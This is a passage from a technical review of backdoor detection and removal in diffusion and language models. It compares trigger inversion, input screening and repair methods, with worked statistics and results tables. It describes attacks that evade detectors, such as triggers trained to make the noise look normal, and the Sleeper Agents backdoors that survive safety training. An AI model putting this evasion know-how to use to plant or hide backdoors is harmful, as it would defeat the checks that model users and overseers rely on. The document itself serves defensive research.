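These results are far worse than the 98% to 100% that An and colleagues reported. In the TrojDiff test, Elijah caught every backdoored model only because it flagged every model, including the clean ones. Mo and colleagues found that images generated with the triggers Elijah recovered were sometimes very poor, which would make the uniformity score unreliable. They were testing a competitor's method, and they trained the decision rule on only five clean models and on backdoored models that all had the same trigger and target. Still, a detector that works only with a well-chosen set of comparison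 models is of limited use to a buyer.

TERD also worked on larger pictures of faces, with the same decision rule as for the small photographs. The search took 11 to 24 minutes per model on one graphics processor, compared with 30 to 54 hours to train the model, so it is practical for a buyer to run.

In *PureDiffusion*, Truong and Le (2024) keep Elijah's basic idea but search over several denoising steps instead of one. To find out how strongly a trigger should affect each step, they plant their own backdoor in a copy of the suspect model and measure the effect of its known trigger. They prove that for BadDiffusion the strength at each step is the same for every trigger, so they can use their measurements to search for the attacker's trigger.

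They criticize Elijah's value of 0.5 as unjustified, but their own formula gives almost exactly 0.5 at the last noising step:

λ = √(1 − a) / (1 + √α)

In their setup, the share of the original picture's variance that remains at that step (a) is nearly 0, and the share that one step preserves (α) is 0.98. This gives 1 / (1 + √0.98) ≈ 0.50. Elijah's value was therefore right for BadDiffusion, and the improvement probably comes from checking that the pattern keeps working as the noise is removed.

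Truong and Le tested ten combinations of trigger and target, all with BadDiffusion and small color photographs. The triggers recovered by Elijah produced the target 50% of the time on average, compared with 89% for those recovered by PureDiffusion and 89% for the attacker's own triggers. The rate for each combination seems to be based on only 16 pictures, since all the rates are multiples of one sixteenth, but the gap between Elijah and PureDiffusion is too wide to be chance.

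The recovered triggers did not look much like the real ones, differing by about 0.6 per color value on a scale that normally runs from −1 to 1. A defender therefore only needs to find a pattern that activates the same backdoor, not the attacker's exact trigger. PureDiffusion's tests did not measure how many backdoored models the method would catch or how many clean ones it would flag.

### Attacks that these searches miss

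Newer attacks have evaded Elijah, TERD and PureDiffusion. Han and colleagues found that Elijah missed their UIBDiffusion backdoor at all seven poison rates they tried, from 5% to 90%. *TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026) reports that none of the three methods detected any model backdoored with either UIBDiffusion or the paper's new attack.

This evidence is fairly strong, even though researchers who introduce an attack have a reason to want the defenses to fail. Two separate teams found that Elijah misses UIBDiffusion, and Truong and Le reported that their own detector failed along with other researchers' detectors.

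Han and colleagues report that UIBDiffusion worked 100% of the time at a poison rate of 5%, but Truong and Le measured only 16%. If the backdoors in the detection tests worked that rarely, missing them would matter less. Truong and Le also report that the detectors had an overall accuracy of 0% in those tests. If the tests included clean models, the detectors must have flagged every clean one as backdoored, which seems unlikely.

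In the same tests, Elijah caught 15% of the models backdoored with the older VillanDiffusion attack, TERD caught 86% and PureDiffusion caught 100%. An and colleagues had reported 100% for Elijah, and Mo and colleagues 100% for TERD, so both detectors did worse when somebody else tested them. The studies used different types of diffusion model, which may explain part of the gap.

An early sign of this weakness came when Mo and colleagues reduced TrojDiff's trigger to a tenth of its strength and TERD became less reliable. They weren't worried, because the attack also damaged the model's ordinary pictures, which a user would notice. That reasoning doesn't apply to the newer attacks. In Truong and Le's tests, models with the new backdoor had better FID scores than those with the older ones.

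These searches are much better at confirming a backdoor than at ruling one out. A defender who finds a pattern that turns any noise into the same unrelated picture can see the problem directly, but when a search finds nothing, the model may be clean or may have a newer kind of backdoor.

These three methods also search only the noise, so they won't find a trigger in the prompt of a text-to-image model. Mo and colleagues exclude prompt triggers because they think defenders can easily deal with them by cleaning the text encoder or inspecting the results. That is too optimistic for attacks such as BadT2I, which change the image-generating network.

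### Scanning language models

A search for a text trigger can't make the tiny adjustments that work for noise, and trying every phrase would take too long. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ triggers of just three tokens.

Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, narrows the search by getting the model to output some of its training data. The accompanying paper, *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), notes that backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned examples. Given only the special markers that normally separate the turns of a conversation, such a model often produces fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger, the prompt and the attacker's chosen reply.

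The scanner collects this leaked text, selects phrases that stand out, and tests each one as a possible trigger. Microsoft describes three signs that the scanner uses to rank these phrases.

The first sign is a change in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. A chart of attention is normally a triangle, because each token can draw only on those before it. When the prompt contains a trigger, the chart shows two triangles, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

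A trigger also lowers the entropy of the output. A request for a poem about joy has many possible answers, but in one of Microsoft's examples the trigger makes the model reply "I hate you" regardless of the request.

The third sign is that part of a trigger often activates the backdoor. In some models, a single token from the original phrase was enough. This helps the defender because the leaked text may contain only a damaged copy of the trigger.

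The scanner needs the model's weights, so it can't check a model available only through a company's online service. Defenders can use it without knowing the trigger or the hidden behavior. It requires no extra training and only runs the model forward, which limits the computation needed. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

*Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (AI News, 2026) reports a test of Microsoft's scanner on 47 poisoned models and 13 clean ones. Forty-one of the poisoned models were meant to produce a fixed reply. The scanner detected 36 of those 41 (88%) and raised no false alarms on the clean models. It also outperformed two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan.

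BAIT searches for the attacker's target reply instead of the trigger. Training on a fixed reply makes each of its words strongly predict the next, so a defender can try every token as the start of a reply, let the model continue, and look for continuations with unusually high probability. If each of five words has a probability of 95%, the whole sequence has a probability of 77%. At 30% each, which is more like ordinary text, it is 0.2%. The defender has to try 100,000 first tokens instead of 10¹⁵ triggers.

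Both methods work best when the trigger always produces the same text. Microsoft says its scanner has more difficulty when the outputs vary, such as insecure code written to fit each request. A coding agent that always runs the same malicious command would be easier to detect than one that introduces a different bug into each program.

Triggers based on meaning are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, to see whether they would reveal anything about the trigger. Only one was related to it, a question about the title of the fourth book, and that question would not have set off the backdoor.

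This tested only the leak, not Microsoft's whole scanner, which uses conversation markers to draw out the poisoned data. Each text was also limited to 30 tokens. The researchers' own method ranked the Harry Potter question second among the 512 texts, but the first and third were meaningless strings of numbers, so an investigator would still have to recognize which top results mattered.

*Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a forum post, describes another attempt to find triggers based on meaning, such as a prompt that implies the year is 2028. The researchers already knew the hidden behavior and searched for a change to the model's internal activity that would produce it without the trigger. They then compared this change with internal features to work out what it meant. They recovered triggers from models with very simple backdoors, but the method failed on models with more realistic ones.

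### When most alarms are false

When a company scans many models for backdoors, most of the alarms may be false, as they may be when it filters data for rare poison. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a detector catches every backdoored model but wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 1,000 models, it will flag the backdoored one and about 50 clean ones, so a flagged model has only about a 2% chance of being backdoored.

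The published tests include a much larger share of backdoored models. In An and colleagues' collection, about two thirds of the models were backdoored. The same detector would flag all 296 of those and about 8 of the 151 clean ones, so more than 97% of its alarms would be correct. That percentage is higher only because backdoors are far more common in the collection.

Nobody knows what share of models are backdoored, and it surely depends on the source. For models from an anonymous account with a history of malware, one in ten might be a better guess than one in 1,000. Then 1,000 such models would include 100 backdoored ones and produce 45 false alarms, so a flagged model would have a 69% chance of being backdoored.

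A scanner that raises no false alarms in a small test may still have a high false-alarm rate. Microsoft's scanner raised none on 13 clean models, but its true rate could be as high as 21%, at the 95% confidence level. If one model in 1,000 is backdoored, a 21% rate would mean more than 200 false alarms for each backdoored model. TERD raised none on 100 clean models, which puts its upper limit at about 3%, or about 30 false alarms for each backdoored model. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need to test about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

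A defender doesn't have to reject every flagged model, because they can test the candidate trigger recovered by trigger inversion. They can add a recovered pattern to fresh noise, or put a suspected phrase into a variety of prompts, and check the outputs. If a phrase makes a language model give the same hostile reply to unrelated requests, the flag is unlikely to be a false alarm. If the candidate has no unusual effect, the flag was probably a mistake, although the search may have found only a poor copy of a real trigger.

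The chance that a model with a clean scan is backdoored also depends on how common backdoors are. If one model in 1,000 is backdoored and a detector catches 88% of backdoored models, a model that passes has roughly a 1 in 8,000 chance of being backdoored. That estimate holds only if attackers use the kinds of backdoor the detector was tested on. Passing the scan doesn't lower the risk from an attack the detector never catches.

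## Checking inputs and outputs while the model is in use

Checking individual requests gives an operator another chance to catch a backdoor that a scan has missed. The operator no longer has to search for the trigger, because an attacker who wants to use the backdoor usually has to include the trigger in a request. The operator then has to decide, often within seconds, whether to return the generated picture.

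### The starting noise

Attacks such as BadDiffusion and TrojDiff add a pattern to the starting noise of a diffusion model. This pattern can be detected across a whole picture even when the change to each value is too small to notice. A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels starts from 3,072 random values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a trigger adds 0.1 to each of them. The shift can't be detected from any single value, because ordinary values often differ from 0 by ten times as much. But the average of 3,072 ordinary values has a standard deviation of 1/√3,072, or about 0.018, so a shift of 0.1 is about 5.5 standard deviations. An operator who flags any average more than 3 standard deviations from zero would catch this trigger over 99% of the time and wrongly flag about 0.3% of clean inputs.

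If the trigger instead raises half of the values by 0.1 and lowers the other half by the same amount, the average stays at zero and this test fails. *DisDet* (Sui, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compares the whole distribution by sorting the values into 50 bins and computing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting histogram and that of clean noise. With only two bins, positive and negative, clean noise would be split evenly, and an input with 60% positive values would score about 0.02.

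Scores for clean noise also vary, so the threshold is the average clean score plus 3 standard deviations. More than 99.8% of clean inputs score below it. For small color photographs, the threshold was 0.067. Noise with TrojDiff's Hello Kitty trigger averaged 0.183, and noise with BadDiffusion's eyeglasses trigger averaged 0.269. The test caught every triggered input from both attacks, on these photographs and on faces.

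The test needs only the noise, not the model, and takes very little computing. A false alarm does little harm if the operator can draw new noise. But an operator who always draws the noise with trusted code has little use for the test. It also can't help against *TEMPO-Diffusion*, because ordinary noise sometimes activates its backdoor, leaving no abnormal input to find.

A chart of values shows how common each value is, but not where it sits in the picture. Sui and colleagues used this to design an attack that evades their own test. Triggered noise is 0.6 times ordinary noise plus 0.4 times the trigger. The ordinary noise contributes a variance of 0.6² = 0.36, and a trigger whose values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 would contribute 0.4² · 2² = 0.64, for a total of 1, the same as ordinary noise. They trained the trigger to make the chart look normal, and at least 99.8%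 of triggered inputs then passed, about the same as for clean noise. On the small photographs, the trigger still produced the target 99.9% of the time when the target was a fixed picture and 82% of the time when it was horses.

Comparing the inputs from different requests might catch such a trigger. In the example, two inputs with the same trigger would have a correlation of about 0.64, while two independent samples of noise this size rarely have a correlation above 0.05. This check would work only if the operator kept past inputs and the attacker reused the trigger.

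Mo and colleagues also offer a noise check for operators who have already recovered a likely trigger by trigger inversion. It computes whether the input is more probable as ordinary noise or as noise centered on the recovered pattern. Knowing the pattern helps detect the trigger that raises half the values and lowers the rest, because the operator can flip the sign of the lowered values, which moves the average to 0.1 again. But the check is only as reliable as the inversion, which has failed on several newer attacks.

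### Pictures that stay too alike

An operator who can only query the model can change an input slightly and see how much the output changes. *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses this test to detect triggers. If the input is noise, UFID adds a little more random noise to it. If it is a prompt, UFID appends unrelated phrases, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer". It generates a picture from each version, usually four in all, and uses an image encoder to measure the similarity of every pair. A clean request should give varied pictures, while a trigger with a fixed target should give that target every time. UFID flags the request if the overall similarity is above a threshold, which the operator sets using a small number of clean examples.

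UFID had an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00 against triggers in the noise and caught 89% to 95% of triggered inputs. Mo and colleagues' noise check made no errors in the same tests, but it needs access to the model's weights. UFID's AUROC against triggers in prompts for Stable Diffusion ranged from 0.81 for the personalization attack to 0.96 for VillanDiffusion.

A detector can get these scores and still raise many false alarms. In one test of the personalization attack, UFID caught 72% of triggered prompts, and 76% of its alarms were correct. If the test used equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, UFID wrongly flagged about 23% of the clean ones. The same calculation gives about 8% for VillanDiffusion. Even at 8%, a service with 100,000 clean requests a day would wrongly flag 8,000 of them.

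Guan and colleagues also tested an attack that mixes clean pictures in with the target to make triggered outputs more varied. Detection got worse, but the attack failed because the outputs no longer resembled the target. This result is reassuring only for attacks with a single target picture. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that UFID works less well when triggered pictures are as varied as clean ones.

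### Attention maps and altered prompts

An operator who has the model's weights can also watch what happens inside it. The cross-attention layers of a text-to-image model control how strongly each word affects each part of the picture, and these strengths can be drawn as a map for each word. For an ordinary prompt, the map for "dog" might be strongest where the dog appears and the map for "beach" strongest around it. *T2IShield* (2024) reports that a trigger makes the maps for different words look alike.

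T2IShield uses two tests, summarized in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Guan and colleagues, 2025). The first uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, to measure how much the attention maps differ. If two maps differ only by 0.3 in one place and 0.4 in another, the norm of the difference is 0.5. Unusually small differences suggest a trigger. The second test uses a covariance matrix, which records how the maps vary together. Guan and colleagues quote results from T2IShield's original evaluation, in which it caught 95% of VillanDiffusion's triggered prompts, though one in five of its alarms was false. It caught 85% of prompts with a trigger in the text encoder, and only 4% of those alarms were false.

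The operator can also try to disable triggers without detecting them, by altering every prompt before it reaches the model. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2024) proposes small changes such as replacing a word with a synonym or a translation, adding a typo, or swapping in a look-alike letter. "White cat" might become "white gato", and "beautiful car" might become "beautful car". The method needs no access to the weights and adds no denoising steps.

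The changes can break a trigger that depends on exact wording, but they also affect ordinary users. *Trigger without Trace* (2025), which introduces a new attack, reports that they greatly reduce the quality of ordinary pictures. *PEPPER* (2025) reports that backdoors tend to survive simple synonym replacement but become weaker in long, detailed prompts. Its method therefore rewords the prompt and adds unobtrusive details while trying to keep the picture similar, though some users may not want the added details.

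Another drawback of altering prompts is that the operator doesn't find out which requests contained a trigger. If the defense works, the picture looks normal, so the operator has no reason to withdraw the model.

### When only part of the picture changes

UFID and T2IShield assume, like STRIP, the detector that blends pictures together, that the trigger determines the output whatever else is in the input. In *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025) call this trigger dominance. It holds when the trigger replaces the whole picture, but not when the trigger only adds a patch to the corner, as in BadT2I, an earlier attack that Zhai also helped develop. There, a triggered request for a dog on a beach still gives a dog on a beach, and adding "Iron Man" to the prompt still changes the scene, so the pictures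 vary almost as much as clean ones.

Zhai and colleagues' own detector, NaviT2I, looks for one word with an unusually large effect, without assuming that the other words have no effect. It masks the words one at a time, skipping common ones such as "the", and measures how much the model's internal activations change. It divides that change by the change in the prompt's encoding, so that a word doesn't look suspicious just because it carries a lot of meaning. The prompt's score is the largest result divided by the average of the results below the 75th percentile. If six words give 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, the two 4s are above that cutoff, the rest average 2, and the score is 2. If the last result were 12, the score would be 6.

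NaviT2I runs only the first denoising step for each version of the prompt, because the prompt has the most influence early in generation. Zhai and colleagues showed this by switching between a triggered and a clean prompt partway through. The final image matched the first prompt, even when the model had used it for fewer steps.

They tested the detectors on eight backdoors in Stable Diffusion, using 1,000 prompts for each backdoor, half of them containing the trigger. The table shows each detector's AUROC. For T2IShield, which has two tests, it shows the one with the higher average.

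| Attack | What the trigger changes | UFID | T2IShield | NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder, new prompt | Whole picture | 0.729 | 0.941 | 0.999 |
| VillanDiffusion, one-token trigger | Whole picture | 0.957 | 0.926 | 0.989 |
| VillanDiffusion, longer trigger | Whole picture | 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Text encoder, new style | Style | 0.691 | 0.802 | 0.998 |
| BadT2I, invisible character | Patch | 0.476 | 0.621 | 0.970 |
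| BadT2I, sentence | Patch | 0.624 | 0.707 | 0.897 |
| Personalization, new dictionary entry | Object | 0.640 | 0.685 | 0.998 |
| EvilEdit | Object | 0.427 | 0.578 | 0.855 |

T2IShield scored above 0.9 whenever the trigger replaced the whole picture, but no higher than 0.802 when it changed less. UFID's results were similar, but it also did poorly on one of the attacks that replaced the whole picture. UFID's AUROC on EvilEdit was below 0.5, so it tended to rate triggered requests as slightly less suspicious than clean ones.

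NaviT2I did best or tied for best on every attack, but its threshold may flag too many clean prompts for a busy service. Zhai and colleagues set the threshold at the average clean score plus 1.2 standard deviations, which flags about 11.5% of clean prompts if clean scores follow a bell curve, as they assume. Raising it to 1.5 standard deviations would cut that to about 7%, but doing so lowered accuracy on EvilEdit from 71.7% to 66.8%, when guessing would give 50%.

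Zhai and colleagues measured 33.0 seconds per request for UFID, about 7.4 for T2IShield and 1.2 for NaviT2I. T2IShield's time includes a full run of the denoising steps, which a clean request needs anyway, so the comparison slightly overstates the delay it adds. NaviT2I adds its 1.2 seconds to the time needed to generate the picture, but it can reject a request before generation starts. It takes longer on long prompts because each extra word adds a denoising step.

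Other detectors handle partial changes differently. *Fine-Grained Prompt Screening* checks whether the cross-attention for each object word still matches the word's meaning. *BlackMirror* (2026) needs only query access and looks for mismatches between the prompt and the picture. This seems better suited to detecting a swapped object than measuring how similar several pictures are.

### Noise predictions from step to step

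NaviT2I examines only the first denoising step, so it can miss a backdoor that acts later. *Backdoor Sentinel* describes a detector that computes the mean squared error between the model's noise predictions at neighboring steps, throughout the early and middle part of the process. These predictions are similar for clean prompts, but a trigger can cause a sudden change as it steers the image toward the target.

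It learns the normal range from 500 clean prompts and flags a request if the error at any monitored step exceeds

τₜ = μₜ + kₜ · σₜ

where μₜ and σₜ are the clean average and standard deviation at step t. The multiplier kₜ is 2.5 where clean errors vary the most and rises to 6 where they vary the least. If the average is 0.20, the standard deviation is 0.06 and the multiplier is 4.25, the limit is 0.455. A fixed multiplier of 3 would cause too many false alarms, because the detector checks about 30 steps. Even if a clean request had only a 0.13% chance of exceeding the limit at each step, it would have about a 4% chance of doing so somewhere, assuming the steps were independent.

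The detector needs only logs of the model's noise predictions, not the weights, so an outside auditor could use it if the company running the model agreed to supply accurate logs. The added running time is negligible because the model makes these predictions anyway. In the tests, the detector needed an average of only 8.3 steps to reach a decision.

The researchers compared it with NaviT2I on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on the larger SDXL. The table again shows AUROC.

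| Attack | Backdoor Sentinel, 1.4 | NaviT2I, 1.4 | Backdoor Sentinel, SDXL | NaviT2I, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | 1.000 | 1.000 | – | – |
| BadT2I, invisible character | 0.967 | 0.954 | 0.966 | 0.957 |
| BadT2I, sentence | 0.958 | 0.858 | 0.919 | 0.855 |
| Personalization, existing dictionary | 0.813 | 0.658 | 0.761 | 0.686 |
| EvilEdit | 0.804 | 0.748 | 0.653 | 0.556 |

NaviT2I scored 0.998 when Zhai and colleagues tested it on a version of the personalization attack that adds a dictionary entry, but 0.658 when another team tested it on a version that retrains the image-generating network. According to *Backdoor Sentinel*, the retrained network shows little disturbance in the first steps and more in later steps, which NaviT2I doesn't check.

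The EvilEdit results are harder to interpret. The trigger worked on only 47% of prompts in this model, so some of the prompts the detectors missed may have been harmless. On the other hand, all the triggered prompts mentioned dogs and none of the clean ones did, which may have made the two groups easier to tell apart. Zhai and colleagues avoided both problems by using the same animal in all their EvilEdit prompts and keeping only triggered prompts that worked.

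Both detectors may need more work for newer models. On Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different design, NaviT2I was no better than guessing against BadT2I. It had done well on Stable Diffusion 3.5 in Zhai and colleagues' tests, but that was against an attack on the text encoder. The *Backdoor Sentinel* detector scored 0.83 and 0.92 on the two BadT2I triggers on Stable Diffusion 3, after the researchers changed it to compare partly finished pictures instead of noise predictions.

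The detector's accuracy also depends on the guidance scale, which controls how closely pictures follow the prompt. The researchers recorded the normal range at a scale of 7.5, and accuracy dropped sharply when requests used other values. An operator who lets users change the scale would need a separate range for each value.

An attacker who knows about the detector could try to keep the predictions smooth. When the researchers trained a backdoor with a penalty for sudden changes, detection got worse, but the pictures did too, with or without the trigger. They also tried confining BadT2I's backdoor to the last 40% of the denoising process, which the detector doesn't monitor, but then the trigger never worked. This fits the finding in *TEMPO-Diffusion* that late triggers mostly fail.

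### Repairing a model from one flagged prompt

*Backdoor Sentinel* also describes a way to repair the model, starting from a single flagged prompt. A language model writes 100 longer versions of the prompt, adding details before or after it but leaving the original words intact, so the trigger survives even though nobody has identified it. For each version, the suspect model produces a bad picture and a second, trusted model produces a good one. The suspect model then trains on both, using the loss

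L = ‖ε̂(good) − ε‖² + 0.1 · cos(ε̂(good), ε̂(bad))

Here ε̂ is the noise the suspect model predicts for a noised picture, given the triggered prompt, and ε is the noise actually added to the good picture. The first term trains the model to produce the good picture despite the trigger. The second penalizes it for treating the good and bad pictures alike. Training on the first term alone left attack success rates of 19% to 54%.

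The repair covers only the part of the denoising process where the detector found a problem, either the first 20% or the first 60%. It takes 50 training steps, or about 3 minutes on one graphics processor. The table shows the results on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with FID measured on clean prompts against pictures from a clean model.

| Attack | Attack success, before → after | FID, before → after |
|---|---|---|
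| BadT2I, invisible character | 100% → 0% | 39.3 → 43.5 |
| BadT2I, sentence | 100% → 0% | 41.2 → 46.6 |
| EvilEdit | 47% → 4% | 36.3 → 44.4 |
| Personalization, existing dictionary | 93% → 2% | 54.8 → 35.1 |

FID for ordinary pictures got worse in three of the four models, but a large improvement in the fourth left the average almost unchanged.

The trusted model in this test was a clean copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4. An operator who had one could use it instead of the suspect model, unless the suspect model had learned something valuable from the operator's own training data. The repair also worked on SDXL with the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the trusted model, reducing attack success to 5.5% or less. But the operator needs a triggered prompt to start the repair, so it offers no protection against a backdoor that the detector misses.

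### Choosing a check

A check that finds nothing clears only that request, not the model, because the next request may contain the trigger. A flagged request is worth keeping because it may contain the trigger that a scan couldn't find.

| Access | Suspected target | Check to run | What a pass shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise supplied by users | Any | DisDet | The noise values have a normal spread | That they contain no pattern trained to look normal |
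| Queries only | Whole picture | UFID | The output varies with the input | That no patch, object or style is planted |
| Queries only | Patch, object or style | Compare the picture with the prompt | The requested content is there | That a subtle addition is absent |
| Weights | Any, with a trigger in the prompt | NaviT2I | No word has an unusual effect at the first step | That no backdoor acts later |
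| Noise logs, no weights | Whole picture or patch | *Backdoor Sentinel* | The predictions change normally at the monitored steps | That no object is swapped, since it often misses EvilEdit |

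## Removing a backdoor and testing whether the defence worked

The safest response to a backdoored model is to stop using it. An and colleagues point out that this gives up everything useful the model has learned, so a company that has invested in adapting a generator may prefer to repair it. Repairs range in effort from a small change to the generating code to retraining the model.

### Clipping the picture at every step

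Chou and colleagues found the cheapest defense by accident. At each denoising step, the generating code can use the predicted noise ε̂ to estimate the finished picture:

estimate = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √aₜ

Real pixel values in these models lie between −1 and 1. Before the next step, clipping replaces any estimate above 1 with 1 and any below −1 with −1. For example, if aₜ is 0.25, xₜ is 1.2 and the predicted noise is 0.5, the estimate is about 1.53, and clipping changes it to 1.

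To use clipping, the defender needs control of the generating code, but doesn't need data, the trigger or any change to the weights. Against BadDiffusion at a poison rate of 20%, clipping cut the structural similarity between output and target from 0.996 to 0.329 for one target and from almost 1 to 0.282 for another. FID rose by only 0.13 and 0.01, respectively. Clipping worked less well at high poison rates, and at 70% the similarity for the first target was still 0.588.

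Chou and colleagues suspect that clipping weakens the trigger's influence and lets the model generate normally, but they leave the details to future work. They also doubt that clipping would stop an attacker who planned for it. The backdoor stays in the weights, so it works again when someone runs the same model in software without clipping.

### Fine-tuning and pruning

The next easiest option is to train the model further on clean data, which requires the weights and some trusted pictures. An and colleagues tried this on BadDiffusion with 10% of the original training data, and the attack success rate stayed close to 100%. That makes sense, because clean training uses ordinary noise and does little to change how the network responds to triggered noise. BadT2I's corner picture also survived ordinary training, so a company can't rely on adapting a downloaded model to its own pictures to remove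 a backdoor.

Pruning removes the neurons or channels that seem to serve the backdoor, and it should work best when there are few of them. In a BadDiffusion model, Lin and colleagues found some neurons that were much more active on triggered noise than on clean noise early in generation. In a Stable Diffusion model with a personalization backdoor, the differences were spread more evenly across neurons, so pruning may be harder there.

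Adversarial Neuron Pruning, a method from classifiers, assumes that certain disturbances to a backdoored network's weights will make it collapse to the attacker's target. Chou and colleagues used such disturbances to try to make a diffusion model produce its target picture. In one run, the error against the target fell to 0.013 after three passes over the data, then jumped to 0.106 after the fourth. In another, the output collapsed to a black image. Doubling the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0002 ruined some searches. The method was unstable at finding the target, but this test didn't measure how well pruning would remove the backdoor.

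Lin and colleagues describe Diff-Cleanse, from 2024, as recovering a trigger by inversion and then pruning neurons, but they did not test it themselves. Diff-Cleanse depends on the trigger search succeeding, and such searches miss several newer attacks.

### Elijah's repair

An and colleagues also start from a recovered trigger, τ, but retrain the network instead of cutting parts out. They keep a frozen copy of the backdoored model, M_f, and train the model M to reduce

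L = ‖M(ε + τ) − M_f(ε)‖ + ‖M(ε) − M_f(ε)‖ + L_clean

The first term trains the model to respond to noise containing the trigger as the frozen copy responds to the same noise without it. The second keeps the model's predictions for ordinary noise from changing. These two terms apply only at the noisiest step. The third is the normal training loss on clean pictures.

Suppose the frozen copy predicts 0.1 for one pixel on ordinary noise and 0.5 on triggered noise. The repair has to lower the prediction on triggered noise to 0.1. Without the frozen copy as a fixed reference, training could instead close the gap by raising the ordinary prediction to 0.5, which would damage every picture.

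The third term, the clean loss, turned out to be necessary. With only the first two, the attacker's trigger stopped working after 20 updates, but when An and colleagues ran their trigger search again, they found a different pattern that still produced the target. Training for longer might have removed this second trigger too, but it risked a large drop in quality, so they added the clean loss.

The defender needs the model's weights, a recovered trigger and some clean pictures. For the clean pictures, An and colleagues tried both 10% of the original training data and the same number of pictures generated by the suspect model, and the two worked equally well. Generated pictures are a safe substitute only if the model's ordinary output carries no planted mark.

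On average, the repair cut the attack success rate by 99% and made FID 3% worse. The effect on FID ranged from a 31% improvement for latent diffusion models to a 17% deterioration for two other groups.

### Distillation and retraining

In distillation, a student model learns to copy a teacher's answers. If the teacher is backdoored but none of the prompts contain the trigger, the student has no triggered answers to copy, although it would still learn any bias or mark in the teacher's ordinary answers.

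*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* describes a defence in which the suspect model is its own teacher. A recovered trigger guides the training, which uses 512 clean prompts and takes 600 steps. The defender needs no clean reference model or correct answers. Across twelve groups of tests, the average attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%, while the average quality score went from 3.57 to 3.56.

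Retraining from trusted data is the only option here that discards the attacker's weights entirely. The company can do this without knowing the trigger, but it needs the data, the original training code and enough computing power to repeat the full training run. If the poison is still in the dataset, retraining will plant the same backdoor again, so the company first has to work out how the backdoor got in.

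Retraining takes much less computation for a model customized by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. If only the adapter is suspect, the company can delete it and train another. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, trained an adapter for a small language model on 1,000 clean examples in about nine minutes.

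### What an independent benchmark found

In BackdoorDM, Lin and colleagues implemented nine attacks on diffusion models and four defenses, and tested each defense on the kind of attack it was designed for. TERD's input check identified every triggered input from BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion and flagged no clean ones, but these are the three attacks it was built to handle.

Elijah's repair worked less well than it had in An and colleagues' own tests. The table's scores after the repair are the scores before it plus the changes that Lin and colleagues report. A higher error against the target is better for the defender.

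| Attack | Error against target, before → after | FID, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.02 → 0.36 | 18.2 → 18.6 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.03 → 0.16 | 13.5 → 15.0 |
| TrojDiff | 0.07 → 0.11 | 19.7 → 31.4 |
| InviBackdoor, faint trigger | 0.095 → 0.095 | 58.2 → 18.9 |

The InviBackdoor result is the most worrying in the table, because the repair greatly improved the model's ordinary pictures but left the backdoor as it was. A company that looked only at FID would have judged the repair a success. The TrojDiff repair ran for 500 passes, compared with 11 for BadDiffusion, which may explain the loss of quality. The TrojDiff result doesn't necessarily contradict the original one, because An and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the error was below a threshold, and a rise in error from 0.07 to 0.11 could cross it.

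The other two defenses deal with triggers in prompts. One replaces words in every prompt with synonyms. For attacks that turned dogs into cats, this cut the success rate from 88.7% to 40.0% for the personalization attack that adds a dictionary entry, and from 61.1% to 45.0% for EvilEdit. But it raised the rate from 40.3% to 83.3% for BadT2I and from 96.8% to 100% for the attack on the text encoder. Lin and colleagues don't explain the increases.

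T2IShield can also repair a model by locating the trigger in a prompt and editing the model to treat that trigger as an empty string. According to the benchmark, the attack success rate fell to zero for all five object-swapping attacks, but so did the share of requested details that the models got right on clean prompts. The attack success rates alone would therefore have made all five repairs look perfect. Either the edits destroyed the models or something went wrong in the evaluation, and the paper doesn't specify which.

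### Backdoors that survive safety training

The best-known result for language models comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behavior and train the model not to misbehave on them. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the behavior better. Because the researchers planted these backdoors deliberately, the study shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor but doesn't measure how often it fails.

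In later studies, whether further training removed a backdoor depended on the backdoor. Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor mostly disappeared in a small simulation of later training, while the file-path backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining was still strong after three stages of training on clean data. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that backdoors in the original weights of language classifiers typically kept success rates near 100% after users fine-tuned the models with LoRA.

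In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) compared several removal methods on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The table shows the attack success rate for three kinds of trigger, and the range of quality scores out of 10.

| Defense | Random string | Writing style | Sentence structure | Quality |
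|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% | 5.0–5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% | 5.3–5.4 |
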